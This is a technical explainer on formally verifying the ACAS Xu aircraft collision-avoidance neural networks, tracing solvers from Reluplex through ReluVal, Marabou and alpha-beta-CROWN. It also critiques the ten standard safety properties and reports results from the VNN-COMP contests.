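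The limit on repairs also guarantees that the search ends. After a split, the node is linear in each case and needs no further splitting, so a chain of nested splits cannot be longer than the number of nodes. In the worst case, the solver splits on every node and produces all $2^n$ linear programs.

Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex is sound and complete. A *sound* verifier never reports that a false property holds, and a *complete* one decides every property given enough time. Reluplex is sound because the two cases of a split together cover every possibility, so splitting never discards a counterexample. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, while their program used floating-point arithmetic, which is faster but rounds its results.

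### Proving that no counterexample exists

Small changes to the same example show how the solver reaches UNSAT. Suppose the input is between 0 and 0.4, and the output must still be at least 0.5. The bounds alone now give the answer:

1. Since $b_1=x$, it is between 0 and 0.4, and so is $f_1$.
2. Since $b_2=-x$, it is between −0.4 and 0, so $f_2=0$.
3. The output $f_1+f_2$ is therefore at most 0.4.

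An output cannot be at most 0.4 and at least 0.5, so no counterexample exists.

When the input is between −0.4 and 0.4, $b_1$ and $b_2$ can each be anywhere in that range, so $f_1$ and $f_2$ can each be as high as 0.4, and the bounds allow an output of up to 0.8. No input produces 0.8, because only one of the nodes can be positive at a time, but the solver computes the bounds for each node separately. Since 0.8 is above 0.5, the bounds no longer rule out a counterexample, and the solver has to split on one of the nodes.

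If the first node is active, then $b_1\ge 0$, so $x$ is between 0 and 0.4. This makes $b_2$ zero or negative, so $f_2=0$ and the output is at most 0.4. If the first node is inactive, then $f_1=0$ and $x$ is between −0.4 and 0. The output is then $f_2$, which is again at most 0.4. Neither case can produce the required output of at least 0.5, so the property holds.

Reluplex had to check only two of the four possible cases for the two nodes, because choosing the state of the first also determined the state of the second. The same effect saves far more work on the ACAS Xu networks.

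### Keeping the number of splits down

Reluplex tightens bounds throughout the search. Any equation in the tableau can supply a new bound. In an example from Katz's slides, $x=y+z$, and $x$ has a lower bound of −2. If $y$ and $z$ are both at least 1, then $x$ must be at least 2. In general, if $x_i=\sum_j c_j x_j$, then

$$x_i\;\ge\;\sum_{c_j>0}c_j\,l_j+\sum_{c_j<0}c_j\,u_j$$

where $l_j$ and $u_j$ are the lower and upper bounds of $x_j$. The smallest possible value of $x_i$ comes from setting the variables with positive coefficients as low as possible and those with negative coefficients as high as possible. Swapping $l_j$ and $u_j$ gives the upper bound.

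If the new bounds show that a node's $b$ is always positive, the node must be active, and the solver can replace its ReLU with the equation $f=b$. If $b$ is always negative, the solver can set $f$ to zero. Unlike a split, this leaves no second case to check.

Ordinary simplex programs tighten bounds sparingly because tightening takes time. In Reluplex, it is worth the time because each ReLU that tightening settles can halve the number of remaining cases. Katz and colleagues' program tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot and went through all the equations once every few thousand pivots.

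They often observed that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening settled the rest. For a network with 300 nodes, that means splitting on about 30, which gives at most $2^{30}$ cases, or about a billion, instead of the $2\times10^{90}$ from splitting on all 300. Katz's slides from the following year put the usual share at 20%, or 60 nodes, which gives up to about $10^{18}$ cases. Both figures are rough observations about the networks they tried, and the share may differ for other networks. The number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of splits.

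Reluplex can skip many of the remaining cases by using conflict analysis, a technique taken from solvers for logic problems. When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current combination of cases is impossible. The solver can then undo the latest split and try its other side, but it can also work out which splits led to the contradiction. Suppose it has made eight nested splits, and the contradiction follows from the fifth but is detected only after the eighth. Trying the other sides of splits six, seven and eight would not remove the contradiction, so the solver can discard all three and go straight back to the fifth.

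Katz and colleagues also describe a shortcut that only helps to find counterexamples. If the lower bound on a node's $b$ is a tiny negative number, the solver can raise it to zero and treat the node as active. This removes a ReLU but also excludes the values of $b$ between the old bound and zero. Any counterexample the solver then finds is real, but if it finds none, one may still exist among the excluded values, so the result is not a proof.

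### Reluplex against general-purpose solvers

Existing solvers could already represent the whole problem. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five of them on eight simple queries, each about whether a particular output could reach a given value. They used two arbitrarily chosen ACAS Xu networks and limited each attempt to four hours.

Four of the five were satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine a search over true-or-false choices with a method for a specific kind of mathematics, here linear arithmetic. The fifth, Gurobi, is a commercial solver for linear programs that can also handle variables restricted to whole numbers.

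| Solver | Type | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | simplex with ReLU rules | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | linear and whole-number programs | 3 | 1 second |
| Yices | SMT | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | SMT | 2 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| CVC4 | SMT | 0 | none |
| Z3 | SMT | 0 | none |

Reluplex solved all eight queries in a total of 137 seconds. Gurobi was faster on three of them, but only Reluplex solved the other five.

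All eight queries had a solution, so the comparison measured how quickly the solvers could find a suitable input. To prove that no such input exists, a solver has to rule out every case instead of stopping at the first success. Eight queries on two networks are also a small sample. The results show that the general-purpose solvers struggled with networks of this size, but they are weak evidence of how much faster Reluplex would be on a typical proof.

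Katz and colleagues give two reasons for the SMT solvers' poor results. The solvers had no built-in support for ReLUs, so each ReLU had to be written as an if-then-else statement, and the solver had to work through the combinations of branches. They also used exact arithmetic, which is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic.

Gurobi's logs showed a sharp divide. It was quick whenever it could solve a query without splitting into cases, and it ran out of time whenever it had to split. For Gurobi, Katz and colleagues had described each ReLU, $f=\max(0,b)$, with two switches, $s_{\text{on}}$ and $s_{\text{off}}$, of which exactly one is 1 and the other 0:

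$$
-M s_{\text{off}}\le b-f\le M s_{\text{off}},\qquad
0\le f\le M s_{\text{on}},\qquad
b\le M s_{\text{on}}
$$

Here $M$ is a very large constant. If $s_{\text{on}}=1$, the first condition forces $f=b$, and the others have no effect because $M$ is so large. If $s_{\text{off}}=1$, the other conditions force $f=0$ and $b\le 0$.

This description is correct, but it may have put Gurobi at a disadvantage. Solvers of this kind usually begin by letting the switches take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. If $M$ is a million and both switches are at one half, $f$ can be anything from 0 to 500,000, almost regardless of $b$, so the linear program gives almost no information about the network. A much smaller $M$ for each node, based on how large its values can get, would have constrained the linear program more tightly.

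## Which properties of the networks were proved, and which failed?

After the eight trial queries, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties that describe how the system should behave. Some apply to a single network and others to nearly all 45, so there were 171 checks in total. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and timed out in 5.

### The ten properties

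Each network covers one previous advisory and one value of τ, the time until loss of vertical separation. The networks score each possible advisory, and the lowest score is best.

| Property | Requirement | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | all 45 |
| 2 | In the same situation, clear of conflict never has the highest (worst) score | the 36 whose previous advisory is a turn |
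| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, clear of conflict is not the best advisory | 42 |
| 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead and flying away, but more slowly than the ownship, clear of conflict is not the best advisory | 42 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, strong right is best | clear of conflict, τ = 0 |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, clear of conflict is best | clear of conflict, τ = 0 |
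| 7 | If vertical separation is large, a strong turn is never best | clear of conflict, τ = 100 |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the best advisory is weak left or clear of conflict | weak left, τ = 100 |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, strong left is best even though the previous advisory was weak right | weak right, τ = 5 |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, clear of conflict is best | strong left, τ = 20 |

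Properties 3 and 4 leave out the three networks for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and a τ of 60 seconds or more, presumably because clear of conflict can be the right advisory when the aircraft have at least a minute before their altitudes conflict.

"Distant" and "near" stand for exact ranges. The angles below are in radians, and a positive bearing means the intruder is to the left.

| Property | Distance (feet) | Bearing θ | Relative heading ψ | Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) |
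|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | at least 55,947.691 | any | any | at least 1,145 | at most 60 |
| 3 | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | at least 3.10 | at least 980 | at least 960 |
| 4 | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0 | at least 1,000 | 700 to 800 |
| 5 | 250 to 400 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −π to −π + 0.005 | 100 to 400 | 0 to 400 |
| 6 | 12,000 to 62,000 | 0.7 to π, or −π to −0.7 | −π to −π + 0.005 | any | any |
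| 7 | any | any | any | any | any |
| 8 | any | −π to −0.75π | −0.1 to 0.1 | 600 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 |
| 9 | 2,000 to 7,000 | −0.4 to −0.14 | −π to −π + 0.01 | 100 to 150 | 0 to 150 |
| 10 | 36,000 to 60,760 | 0.7 to π | −π to −π + 0.01 | 900 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 |

### The 2017 results

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time (seconds) | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | proved | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
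| | 4 | timed out | | |
| 2 | 1 | proved | 463 | 88,388 |
| | 35 | counterexample | 82,419 | 284,515 |
| 3 | 42 | proved | 28,156 | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 | proved | 12,475 | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 | proved | 19,355 | 58,914 |
| 6 | 1 | proved | 180,288 | 548,496 |
| 7 | 1 | timed out | | |
| 8 | 1 | counterexample | 40,102 | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 | proved | 99,634 | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 | proved | 19,944 | 88,520 |

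The checks that finished took about ten days of computing time. Property 1 took almost half of that, averaging 2.7 hours per network, while property 3 took 11 minutes per network. Property 3 was probably faster because it covers a smaller region of inputs. It confines all five inputs to narrow ranges, which lets the solver settle many ReLUs without splitting, whereas property 1 allows any bearing and any heading. Property 7 covers every possible input to its network, and Reluplex could not decide it.

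The solver split on only a fraction of the 300 nodes, even for the harder properties. The maximum depth of nested splits ranged from 21 for property 4 to 69 for property 8. For properties checked on several networks, these figures are averages.

### Why property 2 failed on almost every network

Reluplex found counterexamples to Property 2 on 35 of the 36 networks. The property requires only that clear of conflict not be the worst of the five advisories when a slow intruder is about ten miles away.

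Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and the property applies only to networks whose previous advisory was a turn, so these networks may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. Even a distant intruder can be as little as 44 seconds away, because at these speeds the aircraft can close at 1,260 feet per second.

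This explanation seems incomplete. A bias towards repeating a strong left turn would explain why strong left ranks above clear of conflict, but for clear of conflict to rank last, strong right must rank above it too, and the bias doesn't explain that. One possible cause is the table's penalty for ending a turn too early. If the older table behind these networks already included that penalty, it would push clear of conflict below all four turns.

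The count of 35 is also too high. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced a faster solver called ReluVal, reports that the counterexamples on two networks were false, caused by rounding errors in Reluplex. Those two networks satisfy the property, which leaves 33 failures.

A counterexample shows that a property fails somewhere in its region, but not how often. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) defines the *violation rate* as the share of the region's inputs that break the property. To compute it, a program uses a solver to check whether the region contains both inputs that break the property and inputs that satisfy it. If it does, the program cuts the region in half and repeats the check on each half. This exact count did not finish within 24 hours on the ACAS Xu networks, so the researchers also used a faster randomised method.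 Property 2 is broken when clear of conflict comes last. For four of the networks, the randomised method gave intervals for property 2's violation rate that all lay between 0.45% and 5.01%, each with at least 99% confidence. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) lists exact rates for three others, of 0.15%, 1.43% and 2.20%.

The solver showed that property 2 and the networks conflict, but people who knew the system had to decide which was at fault.

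### The error behind property 8

Property 8 describes an intruder behind the ownship and to its right, flying in nearly the same direction. The aircraft will lose vertical separation in 100 seconds, and the previous advisory was weak left. The network should either continue to advise weak left or end the alert.

After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did one of those things. Katz and colleagues report that the network disagreed with the lookup table on that input, but they do not list its five values. This time they treated the result as an error and planned to correct it by retraining.

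The developers had already seen the same discrepancy in simulations, so the solver confirmed a known problem. This still shows that the method can find real errors. Reluplex refuted one other property, but its users excused that failure, so the 2017 results contain no example of a proof tool catching a serious error that testing had missed.

### Robustness to small changes

Katz and colleagues also tested a kind of property that requires no knowledge of aviation. Small changes to an input can make a neural network give a completely different answer, and a network is *robust* if they do not. A network $N$ is δ-locally-robust at an input $x_0$ if

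$$\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\delta\;\Rightarrow\;N(x)=N(x_0)$$

for every $x$. The left side means that no single input value changes by more than δ, and the right side means that the best advisory stays the same.

Reluplex checked robustness at five arbitrary points on one network, with the neighbourhood size δ set to 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. It proved robustness for all five values at three of the points. At the other two, it proved robustness up to 0.025 and found counterexamples from 0.05 upwards. Proofs for larger neighbourhoods took much longer. For one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds with a δ of 0.01 and four hours with a δ of 0.1.

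The paper does not state the units of δ. If δ is a fraction of each input's full range, a value of 0.01 allows the distance to change by about 600 feet and each angle by 3.6 degrees, while 0.1 allows about 6,000 feet and 36 degrees. The correct advisory would often change within the larger neighbourhood.

*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes two drawbacks of local robustness. A proof at one point does not carry over to others, and someone has to choose a suitable δ for each point. Near a boundary between two advisories, even a tiny change in the input should change the advisory.

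Their global version avoids both problems by comparing scores instead of advisories. A network is (δ, ε)-globally-robust in a region if, for any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ in it,

$$\|x_1-x_2\|\le\delta\;\Rightarrow\;|C(x_1,a)-C(x_2,a)|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every advisory } a$$

where $C(x,a)$ is the score of advisory $a$. To check this, the solver needs two copies of the network, one for each input, which doubles the number of ReLUs. The region is also much larger than a small neighbourhood, so fewer ReLUs settle without a split. In 2017, Reluplex could check global robustness only for networks with a few dozen nodes, far smaller than those of ACAS Xu.

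As a compromise, they kept one input fixed and required every score to stay within ε of its value at that input. With δ at 0.018, Reluplex proved this at all five test points for an ε of 0.03, at four for 0.02 and at three for 0.01. The slowest proof took 10.6 hours on one machine and 2.5 hours on five.

These results cover five points on one of the 45 networks. Robustness also requires only that the advisory stay the same throughout a neighbourhood, so a network that gives the wrong advisory throughout one still counts as robust there.

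### How much the ten properties require

Katz and colleagues chose the ten properties themselves. They wanted to show that the networks advise no unnecessary turns, give no stray alerts within regions that otherwise have the same advisory, and advise no strong turns when there is plenty of time. The choice was well informed, because two of the five authors, Julian and Kochenderfer, had helped to develop the networks. But the paper does not derive the input ranges from an aviation requirement, and some of them are odd. In properties 1 and 2, the ownship flies faster than the speed of sound at sea level, while the intruder flies at 36 knots or less, slower than most aeroplanes can fly. These limits correspond exactly to the top 5% of the ownship's speed range and the bottom 5% of the intruder's, which suggests that the researchers chose them for convenience.

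Property 5 concerns an intruder 250 to 400 feet away when τ is zero. Bak and Tran count any distance below 500 feet at that τ as a near mid-air collision, so the property describes what the network should advise when one is already happening.

The regions are also small. One way to measure a property's region is to multiply the fractions it covers of the five input ranges. By this measure, properties 1 and 2 each cover 0.02% of a network's input space, and property 3 covers about one part in 40 million. Property 4 has no volume because it fixes the relative heading at zero. All the proofs together cover about 0.02% of the input space of the 45 networks. Nearly all of that comes from property 1, which limits the score of the "clear of conflict" advisory but doesn't restrict which advisory is best. The proofs that restrict the best advisory cover about one part in 85,000 of that space.

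Volume is a crude measure, since dangerous encounters also take up little of the space, and a proof about them matters more than one about distant traffic. But property 3 doesn't cover even all head-on encounters. It includes relative headings from 3.10 to π radians but not the mirror-image range from −π to −3.10. Headings of 3.12 and −3.12 differ by only about 2.5 degrees, but the proof covers only the first.

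The properties are weak enough that a network could satisfy many of them while ignoring its inputs. One such network would always give weak left a score of 0, clear of conflict a score of 1 and the other advisories a score of 2. Clear of conflict would then score below 1,500 and never be the best or the worst advisory, which satisfies properties 1 to 4. Weak left would always be the best, which satisfies properties 7 and 8. This network could replace 42 of the 45 networks without violating any of the ten properties, yet an aircraft that followed it would fly in a full circle every four minutes, wherever the intruder was. It would also pass every robustness test, local or global, because its scores never change.

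A less absurd network could also fail by advising clear of conflict for a head-on intruder from ten miles away to just over 1,800 feet, and changing its advice less than a second before the aircraft meet. The new advice could be a turn towards the intruder, because properties 3 and 4 rule out clear of conflict but accept any turn.

The evidence that the real networks are nothing like this comes from their training on the table and from simulation, not from the ten proofs. Katz and colleagues set out to show that a solver could handle networks of this size, and the properties served that purpose well. They have since become a fixed test for solvers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the report on a contest between proof tools, describes a benchmark with the same ten properties, except that it checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks.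 A property can be used to compare solvers even if it is a poor safety requirement or false.

Other researchers have added properties. The ReluVal paper has five more and some separate checks. One of these checks requires a strong right turn from an ownship flying at 10 feet per second, which is below the networks' range for that speed, which starts at 100.

### Properties derived from the network

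Writing a fuller specification by hand is difficult because the set of states that call for a given advisory has an irregular shape in five dimensions. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes doing so as impractical. Several groups have instead tried to obtain properties automatically from data or from the network itself.

*DeepSafe* (2017) groups inputs with the same known advisory into clusters and uses Reluplex to check whether the network gives that advisory throughout each cluster's region. On one ACAS Xu network, it proved 18 clusters safe and found counterexamples in 6. Experts on the system confirmed the 18 safe clusters and dismissed the counterexamples as borderline or short-range cases of little importance.

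Another method, Prophecy, looks inside the network. It rests on the idea that the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs in a layer captures much of the network's reasoning. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how it works on the network for τ = 0 and a previous advisory of clear of conflict:

1. The program runs 384,221 inputs with known advisories through the network and records which ReLUs are active in each layer.
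2. It trains a decision tree to find combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that always occur with the same advisory.
3. It asks Reluplex to prove that every input producing such a combination gets that advisory, including inputs outside the data.

One combination of ReLUs in the fifth layer covered 109,417 of the inputs, all of which had clear of conflict as their advisory. From it, the researchers derived and proved 3,600 properties of the input space, at an average of one minute each. They also turned combinations of ReLUs into readable input ranges. In one example, the network should advise clear of conflict if the intruder is 31,900 to 37,976 feet away, 96 to 144 degrees to the left, and at a relative heading of −2.83 radians, with the ownship flying at 414 to 507 feet per second and the intruder at 300. Experts confirmed that properties found this way were valid, some of which were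 new to them.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turned the method into a general tool that uses Marabou, Reluplex's successor, for the proofs. If Marabou cannot prove a rule, the tool tries again with a narrower one. It first fixes the layer's values to those produced by one known input and, if that fails, fixes the input as well. The last attempt always succeeds, but the proof then covers only that input and shows no more than testing it would.

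The greater difficulty is that these rules describe what the network does, which may not be what it should do. If the network had learned to turn the wrong way in some region, Prophecy could find a rule for that region and prove it. Comparing the outputs with known advisories can catch errors at the data points, but the rule also covers the inputs between them. Someone who knows the correct advisories still has to review each rule, which is feasible for a few rules but hardly for 3,600.

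Irfan and colleagues took the required advisory for each box they checked from the ACAS Xu lookup table, a standard independent of the network. But these boxes leave out the boundaries between advisories, where the top scores are close together and the network is most likely to choose differently from the table.

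## How did the same checks go from days to under two minutes?

Property 6 requires a network to advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. In 2017, Reluplex took 50 hours to prove it for a single network. A year later, ReluVal took 47 seconds. By July 2026, three tools could settle all ten properties, taking less than two minutes for each combination of property and network. The newer tools compute tighter bounds, divide the problem into cases differently and spread the work over many processors.

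### Symbolic intervals

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, by Wang, Pei and colleagues at Columbia University, introduced ReluVal, which does not use simplex. ReluVal starts from the input ranges and computes a range for every node, layer by layer, through to the outputs. If the output ranges rule out a violation, the property holds. Reluplex also tightened bounds during its search, but it derived them from one equation at a time, whereas ReluVal bounds the whole network in one pass.

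Plain ranges soon become too wide. Wang and colleagues show this with a small network that has two inputs, a distance $x$ between 4 and 6 and an angle $y$ between 1 and 5. One hidden node computes $2x+3y$ and the other $x+y$. The output is the first minus the second, and the property requires it to be at most 20. The first node lies between 11 and 27 and the second between 5 and 11. Subtracting these ranges gives 0 to 22 for the output, which is too wide to prove the property. The output can't actually reach 22, because the first node reaches 27 only if $x=6$ and $y=5$, while the second falls to 5 only if $x=4$ and $y=1$.

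ReluVal avoids the problem by passing formulas through the network instead of numbers. Both sums are always positive here, so the ReLUs leave them alone, and the output is

$$(2x+3y)-(x+y)=x+2y$$

which lies between 6 and 16. That proves the property.

The method works less well when a node's sum can be either negative or positive. ReluVal then replaces the lower formula with zero and usually replaces the upper one with the highest number it can reach. These replacements remove the information about how the node depends on the inputs, so the bounds widen again in later layers.

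### Why it helps to have only five inputs

If the bounds are too wide, ReluVal cuts the range of one input in half and recomputes the bounds for each half. In the example above, cutting $y$ at 3 gives output ranges of 2 to 16 and 6 to 20, so even plain intervals are now enough to prove that the output stays within the limit of 20.

Cutting an input's range in two can also settle ReLUs. The two-node network from the Reluplex example outputs the absolute value of its input. For inputs from −0.4 to 0.4, a cut at zero settles both nodes on each side and lowers the upper bound on the output from 0.8 to 0.4, just as Reluplex's split did. In an ACAS Xu network, one cut can narrow the ranges of all 300 nodes.

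Wang and colleagues proved that enough cuts make the bounds as accurate as desired. If each input range is divided into $N$ equal parts, then

$$\text{excess width of the output range}\;\le\;\frac{2L\,w(X)}{N}$$

where $w(X)$ is the width of the original input region and $L$ limits how fast the computed output range can grow with the input range. The cost is the number of boxes, $N^d$ for $d$ inputs. With five inputs, halving every range gives 32 boxes, and dividing each into eight gives 32,768, which a computer can easily check. Wang and colleagues also tried ReluVal on a network that reads handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Halving every pixel's range just once would give about $10^{236}$ boxes.

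ReluVal estimates how strongly each input affects the output, multiplies this by the width of the input's range, and splits the range with the largest product instead of splitting all of them evenly. If the output can only rise or only fall as an input increases, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range. It also runs the midpoint of each box of input ranges through the network to check whether it is a counterexample.

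Symbolic intervals reduced the running time by 99.99% compared with plain intervals and repeated cutting. Choosing which input to cut reduced it by up to 96%, and checking only the ends of a range reduced it by 17%.

### What ReluVal gained on ACAS Xu

Wang and colleagues ran Reluplex again for comparison, so its times differ somewhat from those of 2017.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Speed-up |
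|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 123 hours | 4.1 hours | over 30 |
| 2 | 34 | 34 hours | 33 hours | 1 |
| 3 | 42 | 9.7 hours | 5.3 hours | 2 |
| 4 | 42 | 3.9 hours | 7 minutes | 32 |
| 5 | 1 | 6.4 hours | 3.6 minutes | 107 |
| 6 | 1 | 61 hours | 47 seconds | 4,729 |
| 7 | 1 | over 24 hours | 2.6 hours | over 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 12 hours | 40 seconds | 1,069 |
| 9 | 1 | 32 hours | 4.3 hours | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 6.6 hours | 11 seconds | 2,165 |

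The ReluVal paper reports an average speed-up of 200 times across these ten properties and five of its own. But the total time for the original ten fell only from about 13 days to two, a factor of roughly six. Property 2 alone took two thirds of ReluVal's time, possibly because few inputs violate it, so ReluVal may need many cuts before the midpoint of a box is a counterexample.

Some of the speed-up may come from hardware. ReluVal can check its boxes on several processor cores at once, which is hard to do with a solver like Reluplex. Wang and colleagues mention an 8-core machine in one place and a 16-core server in another. If Reluplex used one core, 16 cores could give at most a 16-fold speed-up. That could explain the gains on properties 2, 3 and 9, but not those on 6, 8 and 10, which must come mainly from the algorithm.

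### Exact outputs from star sets

ReluVal's boxes overestimate what a network can output. *Star sets* make it possible to compute the outputs exactly. A star set has the form

$$\{\,c+V\alpha \;:\; P\alpha\le q\,\}$$

where $c$ is a point, the columns of $V$ are directions, and $\alpha$ is a list of coefficients that must satisfy some linear inequalities. To apply a layer's weights and constants, a program only has to change $c$ and $V$, which introduces no error. At an unsettled ReLU, it cuts the set in two. One piece contains the points where the node's sum is positive and stays as it is. In the other, the program sets the node's value to zero.

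For the absolute-value network, the initial set is the line from −0.4 to 0.4. Cutting it at zero gives two pieces, each with outputs from 0 to 0.4, which is exactly the range the network can produce. For each final piece, a linear program determines whether it contains a forbidden output. If it does, the coefficients identify the inputs that produce that output. NNV, a star-set tool from Vanderbilt University, can construct the complete set of counterexamples this way, according to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

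But every unsettled ReLU can double the number of pieces. The tool nnenum, from Stony Brook University, follows the pieces path by path, where a path is one sequence of active and inactive choices. It combines exact sets with approximations that are faster to compute, such as zonotopes, which are star sets whose coefficients each vary independently within fixed limits. If an approximation of a piece avoids every forbidden output, nnenum doesn't need to split that piece further.

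### From Reluplex to Marabou

The Reluplex team used some of these ideas in Marabou, a program it released in 2019. Reluplex had relied on an external program, GLPK, for its simplex steps, and translating problems back and forth slowed it down. Marabou has its own simplex solver. It still lets a ReLU's input and output disagree temporarily and repairs them later, but it also computes ReluVal's symbolic bounds across whole layers. Whenever the search settles a ReLU, Marabou can recompute these bounds, which may settle others.

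The first version supported ReLUs and maximums. Its developers could add any other piecewise-linear function by writing code to check it, repair it and split it into cases.

Marabou can also divide a problem among many processors. In the developers' ACAS Xu tests, it first spent five seconds on the whole problem. If that wasn't enough, it divided the input region into four parts and allowed 7.5 seconds for each. If a part ran out of time, Marabou divided it again and made the time limit one and a half times as long. Dividing the region often saves time even on one processor, because bounds are tighter in a smaller region.

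The tests covered properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, 180 checks in total. Marabou was generally slower than ReluVal on four cores, which Marabou's developers attributed to ReluVal's stronger reasoning about the network as a whole. On 64 cores, Marabou was faster on average, and both tools solved every check within two hours, except for a few on which ReluVal crashed.

*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) describes a second way to divide the work, by whether a chosen ReLU is active or inactive. Wu, Isac and colleagues write in *Marabou 2.0* (2024) that Marabou now divides the input region by default only if the network has ten inputs or fewer. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so they fall within that limit.

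Version 2.0 also replaced the Reluplex search itself. Instead of repairing ReLUs one at a time, Marabou measures how wrong all of them are together. As long as $f\ge 0$ and $f\ge b$, the error of one ReLU is

$$\min(f,\;f-b)$$

which is zero exactly when $f=\max(0,b)$. The solver tries to bring the sum of these errors down to zero. If it succeeds, it has found a counterexample. If not, it splits on the ReLU that it estimates has the greatest effect on the sum.

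Other changes made the program itself more efficient. Each split used to add equations, which forced the solver to rebuild its tableau. Now a split only changes the bounds of existing variables, which Wu and colleagues found more than halved the simplex solver's running time. Marabou also supports more than ten types of function, including the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. It encloses these two curved functions between straight lines and adds more lines where the fit is too loose.

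In a comparison on 745 checks, some of them from an ACAS Xu network, version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263. Typical peak memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. Each version ran on a single core, so these gains come from the software alone.

Marabou came second in the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verification tools, and first among the tools that did not use a graphics processor (GPU). It solved 594 problems, while the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 721. It competed again in 2024, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, but is not among the tools in the 2025 or 2026 contest. In 2024, its developers were working on a way to learn from failed cases and planned to add GPU support. Marabou can also produce proofs, and Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have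 built a separate program to check them.

### Linear bounds on a GPU

Alpha-beta-CROWN also won in 2025 and 2026. Like ReluVal, it bounds each node with formulas, but it keeps a formula even when a ReLU is unsettled. Suppose a node's sum $b$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. Then

$$\alpha b\;\le\;\max(0,b)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(b-l)}{u-l}$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Both limits are straight lines, so the program can combine them across layers.

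In the absolute-value network with inputs from −0.4 to 0.4, the upper line for each node is $0.5b+0.2$. The first node's sum is $x$ and the second's is $-x$, so the output is at most

$$(0.5x+0.2)+(-0.5x+0.2)=0.4$$

This is the true maximum. ReluVal would have to cut the input to prove it, and Reluplex would have to split on a node.

The lower bound depends on the slope $\alpha$ chosen for each of the two nodes. With slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the output is at least $(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)x$. Slopes of 1 and 0 give a lower bound of −0.4, while two equal slopes give 0, the true minimum. Alpha-beta-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, which improves them in small steps, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search doesn't have to find the best one.

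If the bounds still don't settle the property, alpha-beta-CROWN uses *branch and bound*. It splits the problem into cases, computes bounds for each, and splits again where they are too loose. It can split on an input or on a ReLU. The "beta" in its name refers to the way it makes use of a ReLU split. If the first node is active, then $x\ge 0$ and the output is at least $x$. The original input range would give a lower bound of −0.4. But for any $\beta\ge 0$, the product $\beta x$ cannot be negative, so subtracting it still gives a valid lower bound:

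$$x-\beta x=(1-\beta)x$$

With $\beta=1$, the bound is 0. The program adjusts $\beta$ the same way it adjusts the slopes and does not need to solve a linear program for each case.

Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which a GPU can do for many cases at once. Simplex suits a GPU less well because each pivot depends on the one before.

For some small networks, alpha-beta-CROWN passes the problem to an integer-programming solver, together with tight bounds for each node. Katz and colleagues had given the solver Gurobi a much looser description of the problem in 2017. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that alpha-beta-CROWN can now discard the parts of a region where it has already ruled out a violation, which cut the running time by more than half when checking the stability of neural network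 controllers.

### The 2026 contest

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026, most teams chose a machine with a GPU, but they could also choose one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a tool that gives no answer scores zero. Tools must finish within a time limit but earn no extra points for speed.

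The ACAS Xu benchmark, which runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, has 186 checks. The organisers allow six hours for the whole set, or 116 seconds per check. The table shows the results of seven of the 13 tools.

| Tool | GPU | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | yes | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| PyRAT | yes | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vibecheck | yes | 139 | 47 | 100% |
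| CORA | yes | 137 | 47 | 98.9% |
| NeuralSAT | yes | 139 | 44 | 98.4% |
| nnenum | no | 139 | 44 | 98.4% |
| SuperSimple | no | 54 | 38 | 49.5% |

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses several kinds of zonotope and splits the inputs of small networks.

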